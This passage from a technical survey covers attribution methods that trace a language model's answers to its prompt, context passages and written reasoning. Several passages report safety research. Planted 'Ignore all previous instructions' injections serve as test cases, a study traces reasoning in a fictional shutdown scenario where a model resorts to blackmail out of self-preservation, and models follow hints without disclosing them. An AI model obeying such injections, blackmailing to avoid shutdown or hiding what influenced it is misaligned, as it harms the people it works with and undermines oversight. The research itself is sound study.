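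Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, studied dilution in a related task, finding the training documents from which a model learned a fact. They trained a small Qwen model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so they knew exactly which documents the model had learned each fact from. They then asked the model about a fact and tested whether attribution methods ranked the right documents first.

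The methods score each document by how closely its gradient matches the answer's gradient, both taken with respect to the model's weights. Normally this score is an average over all the document's tokens. One experiment used 50 documents for each of 50 facts, plus misleading documents worded like the questions. The simplest method found 1% of the right documents. Averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised this to 30%.

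There was a second problem in the loss, the quantity whose gradient the methods use. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Yu and colleagues replaced it with −log[p/(1 − p)], the negative log-odds. The two gradients are related by

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log[p/(1 − p)]).

If the model has learned a fact well, it may predict the key token with a probability of 0.99. The usual gradient is then only a hundredth as large as the new one, so the token that states the fact almost disappears from the score. The table shows how many of the right documents the method found with each combination:

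| Loss | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1% | 30% |
| Negative log-odds | 35% | 100% |

So averaging was only part of the problem. Fixing both parts worked much better than fixing either one alone, and it raised the average share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points for six methods.

The results were less clear on an existing benchmark of real facts, where the researchers removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how much its accuracy fell. Changing the loss helped all three methods they tested. After that change, using only the top ten tokens altered the fall in accuracy by at most six points, sometimes for the worse. Dilution seems to matter most when the evidence is in just a few tokens.

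Yu and colleagues didn't test explanations of a model's input, but the same arithmetic could give a long paragraph with one decisive date a low average. Using only the highest-scoring tokens would help in that case, but it would discard any words that count against the output, and someone would have to choose how many tokens to keep. Removing the whole paragraph avoids both problems because it measures the paragraph's effect without adding up hundreds of token scores.

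### What sentence scores leave out

A sentence score doesn't show which part of the sentence matters. "The acting is superb but the plot is dull" might score about 0 because its two halves cancel out, making it look no different from a sentence about the film's running time. Details also matter when checking facts. Xiao and colleagues tested their token method on 197 examples that require matching fine details of a response to its source, and it was right 82% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 70% for a method that compares sentence embeddings. The two methods differ in more than their units, though, since comparing embeddings measures similarity rather than influence.

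The scores also depend on how a program splits the text. In the example about Ana, the first sentence contains a semicolon. If the program also splits the text there, the text has three pieces, each with one of the three necessary tokens, and each piece gets a direct Shapley value of 1/3. The direct score of "Ana is 67" falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although neither the text nor the model has changed. Its summed score stays at 1/3 and its leave-one-out score stays at 1, because neither depends on how the rest of the text is split.

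*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in tables of data. For one person in a set of income records, age was the most important input (a score of 0.99). When the researchers grouped ages into 12 ranges, keeping the same classifier and SHAP program, the score fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth place. Hwang and colleagues warn that a company could choose the ranges to hide discrimination. Similarly, someone could in principle split a document in a way that makes an embarrassing sentence look less important.

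Jullum and colleagues say there is no gold standard for grouping inputs, and that computing several explanations with different groupings may help. If a sentence ranks highly under every reasonable split, its importance is unlikely to be an artefact of any particular split. Sarpong and Commey point out that even methods that arrange units in a hierarchy require someone to choose the levels in advance.

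Sentences also depend on each other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." "He" means Charlie, but if a program removes the second sentence, "He" means John, so the program has changed a fact as well as removing one. The new text is grammatical, so a test for unnatural input would not detect the problem. Scoring the last two sentences as one unit would avoid it, but the program would first have to work out what "He" refers to.

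Direct scores can hide interactions between sentences just as token scores hide interactions between words. The two sentences about Ana each get 1/2, but they would get the same scores if each raised the target score by 1/2 on its own.

The GUTEK paper suggests that words may suit short texts such as tweets, and paragraphs may suit long texts whose sentences depend heavily on each other. It also considers finding the important sentences first, then scoring the words in them. This greatly reduces the number of combinations and restores some of the detail, but removing those words still produces unnatural text.

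## Which passages in the context led to the answer?

Programs often give a language model a question along with some text, such as search results, a contract or a patient's notes. Researchers call this text the context. Context attribution traces a statement in the model's answer to the parts of the context, usually sentences or whole documents, that caused it.

### Causing a statement and supporting it

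A passage can cause a statement without supporting it. Suppose a report says that profits fell by 3% after two years of growth, and a model writes that profits grew by 3%. Nothing in the report supports this, but the sentence about profits probably caused it, and someone trying to fix the error would want to find that sentence. A passage can also support a statement that the model would probably have made without it, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

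Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the search for passages that caused an answer contributive attribution, and the search for passages that support it corroborative attribution. The citations that many AI systems add to their answers are corroborative. Developers train or prompt a model to cite its sources, then check whether the sources support the statements. In *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens*, Albarede, Moreno and colleagues (2025) want a cited document to support the statement and also to be one the model relied on. Their system isn't post hoc, because they fine-tune the model to attribute its answer as it writes.

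### ContextCite

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for causes. It adapts LIME to generated answers:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Make altered copies of the context by tossing a coin for each sentence to decide whether to keep it. The list of switches v records which sentences a copy keeps.
3. Run the model on each copy and record p, the probability of the original answer.
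4. Convert p to log-odds, g = log[p/(1 − p)]. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, but log-odds have no limits, which makes them easier to fit with a linear formula.
5. Use the LASSO to find the intercept b and the weights w that minimise Σⱼ [g(vⱼ) − b − w·vⱼ]² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|.

The weights are the context sentences' scores. The last term, with strength λ, pushes most of the weights to exactly 0. To explain one sentence of an answer, the program records that sentence's probability given the altered context and the preceding part of the answer.

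In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and ContextCite explained the answer using only 32 altered copies of the context. Ordinary regression would need at least 99 copies to find 98 weights and an intercept. The LASSO can use fewer because most of the weights are 0. The number of copies it needs grows roughly with k log d, where k is the number of sentences that matter and d is the total. Doubling a context from 100 sentences to 200 raises log d by only 15%. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each.

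The scores can also show how a model combined several facts. When asked which artist had worked with the band King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011, Llama-3-8B answered Steven Wilson. The four sentences with the highest scores identified "Grace for Drowning" as a solo album by Wilson (1.82), gave its release date as September 2011 (1.79), described who Wilson is (1.71), and mentioned his work with King Crimson (1.46).

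Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents; TyDi QA, whose questions are about whole Wikipedia articles; and a set of news stories to summarise. With 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, average attention and the similarity of sentence embeddings on both the top-k drop and LDS. Average attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini, a smaller model. ContextCite also found more influential sentences than KernelSHAP, especially with few copies.

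Trinh and colleagues later compared four methods and found that ContextCite had the highest LDS, from 0.77 to 0.97, for all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. Although LDS favours ContextCite, values this high mean that the effects of removing sentences are mostly additive on these tasks, whereas the effects of removing words from "not interesting" were far from additive.

Hidden instructions are a good test of whether a method finds causes, because researchers know what changed the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions such as "Ignore all previous instructions" in the context. For one type of attack on Llama-3-8B, ContextCite gave its top score to the planted text in 90 of 91 successful attempts. On Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 attacks that a program had optimised.

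When Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, the top score went to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. This counted as a failure because the planted text did not score highest, but it was arguably a success, since the model still refused when the researchers removed that text.

Using 32 copies takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer. A program can run the copies in parallel and use them to explain every sentence of the answer, but this is still a lot of computation for a service that answers millions of questions.

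### Scoring large passages first

Scoring documents before sentences can reduce the number of model runs. With ten documents of 20 sentences each, removing every sentence in turn takes 200 runs. Removing each document in turn, then each sentence of the two documents that matter most, takes 10 + 40 = 50 runs.

*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to Shapley values, going from documents to sentences to words. To avoid repeating work, it stores every answer the model has given, since altered copies of a text often lead to the same few answers. The model checks all the stored answers in one pass and writes a new one token by token only if none of them fits. For models that encode each document separately before combining them, *TextGenSHAP* encodes each document only once.

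Computing ordinary Shapley values for tokens took 12 to 20 hours per question on one graphics processor, with ten documents and 100 random orders of removal. TextGenSHAP took about an hour or less. With ten orders, it cut the time for T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, from about two hours to five minutes. Scoring whole documents took less than ten seconds on a model that encodes documents separately.

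Enouen and colleagues then re-sorted search results by the document scores, aiming to put passages containing the answer first. On one set of questions, this raised a measure of recall from 84.23 to 88.53, but sorting by attention did almost as well (88.35). On another set, sorting by Shapley values lowered recall from 80.18 to 77.33. The researchers attribute this to the data, which had relevance labels for only ten passages per question. After they used a model to label more passages, sorting by Shapley values raised recall from 84.53 to 86.43. These tests measure whether influential passages also support the answer, so they are only indirect evidence that the scores identify the passages that caused it.

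*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) speeds up leave-one-out in three ways. First, it reuses the calculations for the text before the removed sentence, which stay the same because a language model processes each position using only the text before it. This saves about half the work without changing the scores. Second, it scores paragraphs before sentences. On HotpotQA, the effect of removing a paragraph had a 0.97 correlation with the summed effects of removing its sentences one at a time. Third, a small model from the same family can calculate how likely the large model's answer is without each sentence. Its scores can replace the large model's or be used to choose which sentences the large model scores.

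Together, these shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster for models with about 70 billion parameters. Scoring the context then took a thirtieth of the time it took to write the answer. But a small model may know fewer facts than a large one, and so rely more on the context. Liu and colleagues also measured AttriBoT's accuracy by whether it finds the same standout sentences as exact leave-one-out. This doesn't test whether leave-one-out itself is right.

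The shortcuts may sometimes reduce accuracy more than this suggests. When Trinh and colleagues used Llama 3 8B, removing ContextCite's top choice lowered the answer's probability more than removing AttriBoT's on all three datasets. Exact leave-one-out picks the sentence whose removal lowers that probability most, so ContextCite's top choice couldn't have lowered it more if both methods scored the same sentences for the same answer.

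*TracLLM* (2025) introduced another framework for long contexts, which uses a guided search to reduce the number of runs, then combines and denoises the scores. In the tests by Trinh and colleagues, its LDS was between 0.64 and 0.82, always below AttriBoT's. But TracLLM did best in seven of nine comparisons on their combined measure of how well a model answers questions with only the top passages and how well it answers without them. With Qwen3-8B, TracLLM's top passage alone provided 86% of the full context's benefit, and removing it eliminated 44% of that benefit. The figures for ContextCite's top passage were 53% and 21%. A high LDS therefore doesn't guarantee that a method will find the passage a model needs most.

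### Learning from earlier removals

ContextCite starts from scratch with every answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found that attention heads offer a basis for attribution that carries over from one answer to the next. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini listed a kicker's field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to those three numbers in the context, while two other heads gave high weights to seemingly unrelated text.

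Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head:

score of a sentence = Σₕ θₕ × Aₕ.

Here Aₕ is the attention that head h gives to the sentence while the model writes the answer, summed over the sentence's tokens and averaged over the answer's tokens. AT2 learns the coefficients θₕ from training examples by removing random parts of the context and finding the coefficients that best predict the effects. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, it learns only 1,024 coefficients. Scoring a new answer then requires no removals, because the model has already computed the attention weights.

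AT2 was about as accurate as methods that make many removals for every answer, and it needed several times less computation. It worked even on models for which simply averaging attention weights was quite inaccurate. Using it to cut less important text from the context also improved answers to HotpotQA questions. This doesn't make attention an explanation by itself, since removals determined how much each head should count. A developer also has to repeat the training for each new model and needs access to its attention weights.

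### Working from text alone

When a service returns only text, a program can compare the model's answer to each altered prompt with the original answer, as TokenSHAP and ConceptX do. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, compared several measures of closeness:

- the cosine similarity of the two answers' embeddings
- BERTScore, which compares the answers using embeddings of their individual tokens
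- BARTScore, the probability that a second model would write the original answer if given the new one
- the odds that one answer logically follows from the other, according to a model trained to judge this.

The researchers recommend log-probabilities when available, because explanations based on them did well on every measure used in the test. Among the methods that need only text, BERTScore came closest to the same results.

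The MExGen framework scores sentences first, then phrases or words within the most important sentences. One version, C-LIME, removes only a few of these units at a time and limits the number of runs to a fixed multiple of the number of units, such as ten times, while LIME uses thousands of runs by default. Another version, L-SHAP, calculates Shapley values within a small window of neighbouring units.

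The table compares these with leave-one-out and PartitionSHAP, the SHAP software's standard method for text. It shows how much the output changed, on average, as the researchers removed up to 20% of the tokens, starting with the highest-scoring ones. Larger changes are better. The rows for Flan-UL2 use a text-based measure and the others use log-probability, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

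| Task | Model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence news summaries | DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| One-sentence news summaries | Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| Longer news summaries | DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Longer news summaries | Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Questions about a paragraph | Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

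C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP every time, but by a wide margin only on DistilBart, where even leave-one-out did much better than PartitionSHAP.

The researchers also showed explanations of DistilBart's summaries to 88 people at a technology company who work with language models. Significantly more of them thought C-LIME explained the summary better than L-SHAP, and BERTScore better than log-probability. They had no significant preference between scores for sentences alone and scores that included phrases. The participants could not see what had influenced the summaries, so their answers are evidence of plausibility. This may be why they preferred BERTScore even though log-probability did better in the automated tests.

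MExGen still has to query the model many times for each answer. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* presents ESCI, which needs no queries after training. ESCI uses prompts and responses collected from a model to train a network that gives a low number, called an energy, to text that belongs together and a high number to mismatched pairs. It then trains a second network to select a few prompt sentences. These should have low energy when paired with the chosen sentence of the response, and the remaining prompt sentences should have high energy.

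The whole system has 181 million parameters and takes 20,000 queries to train. A sentence-level version of LIME used 1,000 queries per prompt, so ESCI uses fewer queries in total after 20 prompts.

To test it, the researchers had models write short biographies from lists of facts. They then had the models write new biographies from only the selected facts, or from only the others, and measured how strongly each new text implied the original sentence. A good selection should produce a large difference between the two. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 0.108 with ESCI, 0.131 with LIME and −0.244 with random selections. For Gemma-2-9B, it was 0.228, 0.250 and −0.283.

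ESCI looks weaker when the test uses the probability of the original sentence. On this test, the difference for Llama was 0.124 with ESCI, 0.421 with LIME, and 0.725 with simple word matching between the facts and the biography. ESCI learns which sentences tend to go together, and it explains a response without checking what would happen if part of the prompt were removed. Its scores are therefore closer to a measure of support than of cause, and the paper describes them as observational.

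### When two documents say the same thing

Suppose two documents in the context both contain the answer. The model gives the answer with probability 1 if it has at least one of them, and with probability 0 if it has neither.

Leave-one-out gives both documents a score of 0, as it did for "superb" and "brilliant". Shapley values give each document 1/2, because whichever comes first raises the probability from 0 to 1. A linear surrogate fitted to all four combinations also gives each document 1/2, with an intercept of 1/4, but its predictions are wrong every time:

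| Documents present | Actual probability | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |
| One | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 1.25 |

ContextCite fits log-odds, so it can't predict a probability above 1. But it still adds up the documents' separate effects, so it can't represent a document that matters only when the other is missing. If the real probabilities are 0.01 with neither document and 0.99 with one or both, the same fit without the LASSO penalty predicts 0.09 with neither, 0.91 with one and 0.999 with both.

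The scores shrink quickly as more documents repeat the same fact. If any one of m documents is sufficient, each has a Shapley value of 1/m. The surrogate's weight is 1/2ᵐ⁻¹, because a document makes a difference only when the coin tosses have removed all the others. With ten such documents, the Shapley value is 0.1 and the surrogate's weight is about 0.002. If ten search results report the same news, ContextCite might therefore give all of them scores close to 0.

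Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a linear surrogate may fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest setting aside a few altered copies to check the surrogate's predictions, for example with LDS. This would catch severe cases, but the LDS over the four combinations in the two-document example is still 0.82.

Removing more text at a time makes repetition easier to detect. If each document has only a 10% chance of staying, nine others are all missing 39% of the time. A version of Enouen and colleagues' method that keeps 10% of the input had the best recall in all three of their search tests, perhaps partly for this reason. By contrast, a method that removes two random sentences at a time from a context of 100 has a 1 in 4,950 chance of picking a particular pair, so it rarely removes both copies of a repeated answer. Leave-one-out also fails if it starts with whole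 documents, because it discards both copies of the answer before scoring their sentences.

A program can avoid these problems by removing the two documents together, which gives them a joint score of 1. It would have to identify which documents to group, though similar embeddings might help.

Whether 0 or 1/2 is the better score depends on what it is used for. Someone shortening the prompt can delete either document, as a score of 0 suggests, but deleting both would lose the answer. Someone tracing the answer to its sources needs to see both documents, so scores of 1/2 are more useful. Real contexts can contain a lot of repetition. With Qwen3-32B, TracLLM's top three of six passages provided all of the context's benefit on their own, yet removing them eliminated only 44% of that benefit.

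### When the model already knows the fact

A passage can also get a low score because the model learned the same fact in training, as in the earlier pandas example. In July 2026, Trinh and colleagues reported creating this situation on purpose by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on cybersecurity texts. They used 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six passages: three from those texts and three from texts the models had not seen during fine-tuning. They compared the scores from ContextCite, TokenShapley, AttriBoT and TracLLM before and after fine-tuning.

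The rankings changed a great deal after fine-tuning. Agreement between the old and new rankings was between 0.34 and 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical and the top places count most. Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.32, so the lowest results are hardly better than chance. Scores from the three methods that use the answer's probability generally fell. TokenShapley uses the model's internal representations instead, and its scores changed only slightly, although its rankings were also unstable. Some of the instability may have nothing to do with learned facts, since fine-tuning changes a model in other ways and some methods rely on random sampling. Fine-tuning the models on unrelated texts would show how much the rankings change when the models do not learn those facts.

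Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could separate context from memory. They used questions that a model could answer without any passages only after fine-tuning, and used each passage's score to guess whether the passage came from the fine-tuning texts. The best result, from TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B, was 52% correct, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is not very surprising, because the model already knew the answers, so removing any of the six passages might make little difference, whether or not the model had seen that passage before.

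As with the pandas passage, a low score seems correct if it is meant to measure only how the passage's text changed the answer. Trinh and colleagues distinguish this effect from the contribution of the knowledge the passage contains, and they want scores to reflect both. Removal methods don't measure the knowledge's contribution. Their scores therefore seem unsuitable as citations, since a fact-checker who discards low-scoring passages may discard the best evidence.

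A problem like that of the two documents arises when the model's memory contains the same fact as the passage. The model may have taken the fact from the passage even though it could have answered from memory. Removing the passage can't show whether it did, and nobody can simply remove the memory to test the passage alone.

It can also be hard to tell why every sentence scores low. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B a Wikipedia article and asked which party the Australian politician Robert Askin represented. The model answered the Liberal Party, but no sentence scored above 0.04. For a summary of a news story about a fraud investigation, the top sentence scored 34.3. Perhaps the model already knew Askin's party, or perhaps the article mentioned it so often that no single sentence mattered. Running the model once without the article would help to decide. If the answer stays likely,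 the model probably knew it. Otherwise, the article probably repeats it.

This check can mislead when the answer has several sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues imagine a context that gives a man's year of birth, and the response "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite keeps the first sentence in place while it scores the second, so the second stays likely even without the context. The context did lead to the statement about his age, but only through the first sentence.

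## How is influence traced through a model's written reasoning?

Many current models write hundreds of sentences of reasoning before they answer, so most of the prompt's influence may reach the answer indirectly, as the year of birth reached the statement about the man's age. One way to trace this influence is to score how much each sentence draws on every earlier one, then combine the scores. Another is to rerun the reasoning from a chosen sentence and see how often the answer changes.

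### Why direct scores miss most of the prompt's influence

Suppose a prompt contains two sentences, A and B, and the model writes one sentence of reasoning, r, before its answer. An attribution method assigns 0.8 of r's score to A and 0.2 to B. It assigns 0.9 of the answer's score to r and 0.05 each to A and B. A and B have equal direct scores for the answer, but the answer rests almost entirely on r, which came mostly from A. It would be a mistake to conclude from the 0.9 that the prompt hardly mattered, and Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy.

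Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured this problem with AttnLRP. They had Qwen3-8B find several facts scattered through a long text, and checked what percentage of the tokens it needed were among the 10% of prompt tokens with the highest scores. The figure was 26% when the model answered directly and under 10% when it reasoned first, although its answers were correct both times. As the reasoning got longer, the reasoning tokens' share of the total score rose from about 80% to over 90%.

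### Adding up influence along paths

In December 2025, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* introduced CAGE, which adds the indirect influence back in:

1. Use an ordinary attribution method to score how much each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence, in both the prompt and the output.
2. Replace negative scores with zero, then divide each sentence's scores by their total so that they add up to 1.
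3. Treat the scores as arrows from earlier sentences to later ones. Multiply the scores along each path from a prompt sentence to the answer, and add up the paths.

In the example, each prompt sentence has one direct path and one through r:

A: 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77

B: 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.23.

For a longer text, let W be the table of scores from step 2. Then W² covers all paths of two arrows, W³ all paths of three, and the total is

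W + W² + W³ + … = W(I − W)⁻¹.

The sum comes to an end because arrows only point forward. Attention rollout multiplies weights across layers in much the same way.

If the underlying method scores tokens, CAGE averages the scores over all pairs of tokens in two sentences. Averaging can rank a short sentence above a long one that contains the decisive word, and this distortion affects every path through those sentences. Removal methods avoid it because they can remove a whole sentence at once.

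The researchers tested CAGE with five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they inserted "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of arithmetic problems. They measured coverage, the proportion of original sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the score. CAGE had better coverage than direct scores in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. With sentence removal on Qwen3-4B, coverage rose from 0.19 to 0.44. But the best coverage for any method was 0.64, so more than a third of the original sentences still fell outside that range. The measure also assumes that every original sentence matters about equally, which isn't obvious.

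CAGE won all 120 comparisons on deletion tests, with average improvements of 11% to 16%. Step 2 turned out to be important because without it, scores can grow as they multiply along paths, and negative scores can flip the sign of everything behind them. However, this step prevents CAGE from showing that a prompt sentence counted against the answer. Dividing by the total also hides how much the earlier text mattered. Even if the model would have written a sentence without the earlier text, that text's tiny scores still become shares that add up to 1.

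### Does influence multiply along paths?

Multiplying assumes that the answer uses r's sources in the same proportions as r does. Suppose r is "Ana paid £40 in March", with the amount from prompt sentence A and the month from prompt sentence B, and the question is how much she paid. If r draws 0.5 from each and the answer draws only on r, A and B both get a path score of 0.5, even though changing the month in B would not change the answer.

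The deletion tests can't rule out such errors, because they remove a prompt sentence and measure the probability of the original output without letting the model write new reasoning. A better test would remove A, let the model reason again, record how often the answer changes, and then do the same for B. CAGE's better results suggest that path scores are a better summary than direct scores, but not that the arithmetic of paths describes what the model does. The paper calls the graph an abstraction, not a depiction of the internal computation.

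### Faster methods for long reasoning

Most token methods explain one output token at a time, so tracing influence through thousands of reasoning tokens means thousands of calculations. Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, treats many target tokens as one. In attention, source token j sends position i the vector αᵢⱼvⱼ, where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight. The total that it sends to a group of positions is therefore

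vⱼ × Σᵢ αᵢⱼ,

and the program needs to compute vⱼ only once. A token's score depends on how much the group's summed vector would shrink without that token's contribution.

FlashTrace first explains the answer. It then explains the reasoning, weighting each reasoning token by the score it has just received, and adds the results. In the example with A and B, this again gives 0.77 and 0.23. The main experiments used only one extra pass over the reasoning, which leaves out any influence that remains in the reasoning after that pass.

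FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds to explain 5,000 generated tokens, compared with more than 38 minutes for the fastest of the older methods. On a set of multi-step questions, it took 0.72 seconds, compared with 11.2 seconds for an exhaustive version that traces every reasoning token separately. Pan and colleagues say that the two versions match in accuracy, though FlashTrace's deletion score was about 10% worse (0.128 against 0.116, where lower is better).

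How much more accurate FlashTrace is than older methods depends on the test. In one task, the model has to follow a variable through a series of assignments. Both Pan and colleagues and Liang and colleagues, who developed DeltaTrace, measured how many of the relevant tokens were in each method's top 10%:

| Method | Pan and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Information Flow Routes (an older method that tracks contributions between layers) | 14% | 81% |
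| AttnLRP | 21% | 83% |
| FlashTrace | 70% | 72% |
| DeltaTrace | not tested | 94% |

The newer method led the older ones by about 50 points in Pan and colleagues' original test but trailed them by about 10 in Liang and colleagues' test. Pan and colleagues left out only the tokens that the model had written, while Liang and colleagues ranked only tokens in the body of the text. The older methods may have given high scores to the question or the instructions, which would hurt them only in the original test.

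DeltaTrace doesn't multiply along paths. It usually explains the log-probability of the reasoning and answer together, so a prompt sentence gets credit for making the reasoning likely as well as the answer. The drawback is that it also gets credit for reasoning that didn't affect the answer. In a timing test on 16 examples, DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds and FlashTrace took 12.2. DeltaTrace also beat FlashTrace on 9 of 13 deletion tasks with Qwen3.5-9B, a model that replaces some of its attention with a running memory.

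Similar methods exist for models that reason about images. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) reports a method that builds its table of influence once and reuses it. As a result, explaining every generated token took 0.26 seconds, compared with 0.24 seconds for a single span.

### Rerunning the reasoning from a chosen sentence

All these methods keep the model's reasoning as it was. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, instead measured what happens when the reasoning takes a different turn. For each sentence S, they had the model continue 100 times from just after S and 100 times from just before it. Of the continuations from just before S, they kept those that began with a sentence of different meaning, judged by comparing embeddings. The importance of S is

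KL(answers without S ‖ answers with S),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is 0 if they are identical.

The experiment used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect solution for each. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. In sentence 13 the model switched to converting the number to decimal, and its chance of reaching the correct answer rose sharply.

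An older approach interrupts the reasoning after each sentence and forces an immediate answer. It missed the importance of sentence 13 because the model had a plan at that point but hadn't calculated anything. Across the 20 solutions, forced answers made calculations look most important, while resampling gave more importance to sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work, such as those starting with "Wait". Once the model has chosen a plan, it usually does the calculation whether or not a particular sentence starts it.

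The average solution had 144 sentences, so resampling all of it takes about 14,400 continuations. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) proposed AttriCoT, which needs far less computation. It removes one unit of the prompt or reasoning at a time, keeps the rest of the text fixed, and fits a linear formula to the changes in the log-probability of every later unit. A text of 100 units takes about 100 runs, none of which generates new text, and each of the nearly 5,000 pairs of an earlier and a later unit gets a score.

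*Thought Anchors* includes a method that blocks attention to one sentence at a time and needs a similar amount of computation. AttriCoT did better in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, on a test that removes the top-scoring units. On one set of school mathematics problems, it scored 217 with a 14-billion-parameter model, against 182 for blocking attention and 154 for the best result from asking a language model which units mattered (higher is better). The test favours AttriCoT, which also works by removing units. AttriCoT measures something narrower than resampling does, since it can't show that the later reasoning would have been different without a sentence.

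Its scores suggest that models rely heavily on the prompt at first, then less, then more again between about 50% and 80% of the way through their reasoning. Wei and colleagues think the models are checking a possible answer against the question, but have not yet tested this.

### What makes a step important?

A model may return to an idea after researchers remove it, so Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. They applied this to a fictional scenario in which a model learns that a manager plans to shut it down, and sometimes responds with blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail stood out under the new measure, whereas all kinds of sentence had looked about equally important under the original one. Sentences about self-preservation were easy to remove, and removing them had almost no effect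 on the outcome.

Researchers have compared ways of inserting a new sentence, such as an ethical doubt, into a model's reasoning. Handwritten sentences mostly had little effect on how often the model resorted to blackmail, while sentences the model itself had produced at the same point had much larger effects. Experiments that edit reasoning by hand may therefore underestimate how much the reasoning affects what the model does.

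Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, object that KL has no direction. It can be high because a step moved probability from one wrong answer to another. They use the step's advantage instead:

advantage = p(same final answer | text up to and including the step) − p(same final answer | text before the step).

They estimated each probability from 50 continuations generated by small Qwen3 models, and called a step consequential if it clearly changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of steps met this threshold, and even fewer did when the model used its long "thinking" mode. In that mode, calculations and expressions of doubt were among the steps most often consequential in correct solutions. The low rank of calculations in *Thought Anchors* may therefore not hold for other models and measures.

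A necessary step can also have an advantage of zero. If a model always works out part of a logical expression correctly, writing that part down doesn't change its chance of success, even though a mistake there would make the answer wrong. Advantage shows where the outcome was still uncertain, so it can't be used to identify which steps the answer depends on.

Du and colleagues seem to overlook this. With thinking mode on, the share of solutions that were likely to succeed from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%, and they infer that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to write. But every continuation from the first step includes a full round of reasoning, so the result shows only that the reasoning reliably succeeds.

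### Is one sentence one step?

Bogdan and colleagues chose sentences because they are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several steps. Du and colleagues instead split the text at blank lines. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) splits it at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", then scores the segments with Integrated Gradients.

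Some influences are spread across many steps of the reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and picked 40 cases where the model followed a wrong hint without mentioning it. They then copied the start of each piece of reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small choices, including how often the model reconsidered, with "Wait" appearing 30% less often. A ranking of sentences would give each sentence a low score and miss their combined effect.

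The wording of a step doesn't reliably show how important it is. In one solution studied by Du and colleagues, two steps both began with "Alternatively" and suggested looking for an error. One had no effect, while the other raised the chance of the model's final answer from 52% to 94%. Language models asked to pick out consequential steps did only a little better than chance. Models trained for the task did better on incorrect solutions, where 55% to 60% of their most confident choices were right, but only 8% to 16% of those choices were right on correct solutions.

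### Does the written reasoning carry the computation?

A model could work out its answer internally from A and B and write an r that doesn't affect it. Path scores would still be right if the underlying method detected that the answer didn't depend on r. If the method gave r a high score, for instance because the model attended to it, the path scores would wrongly show A and B influencing the answer through r.

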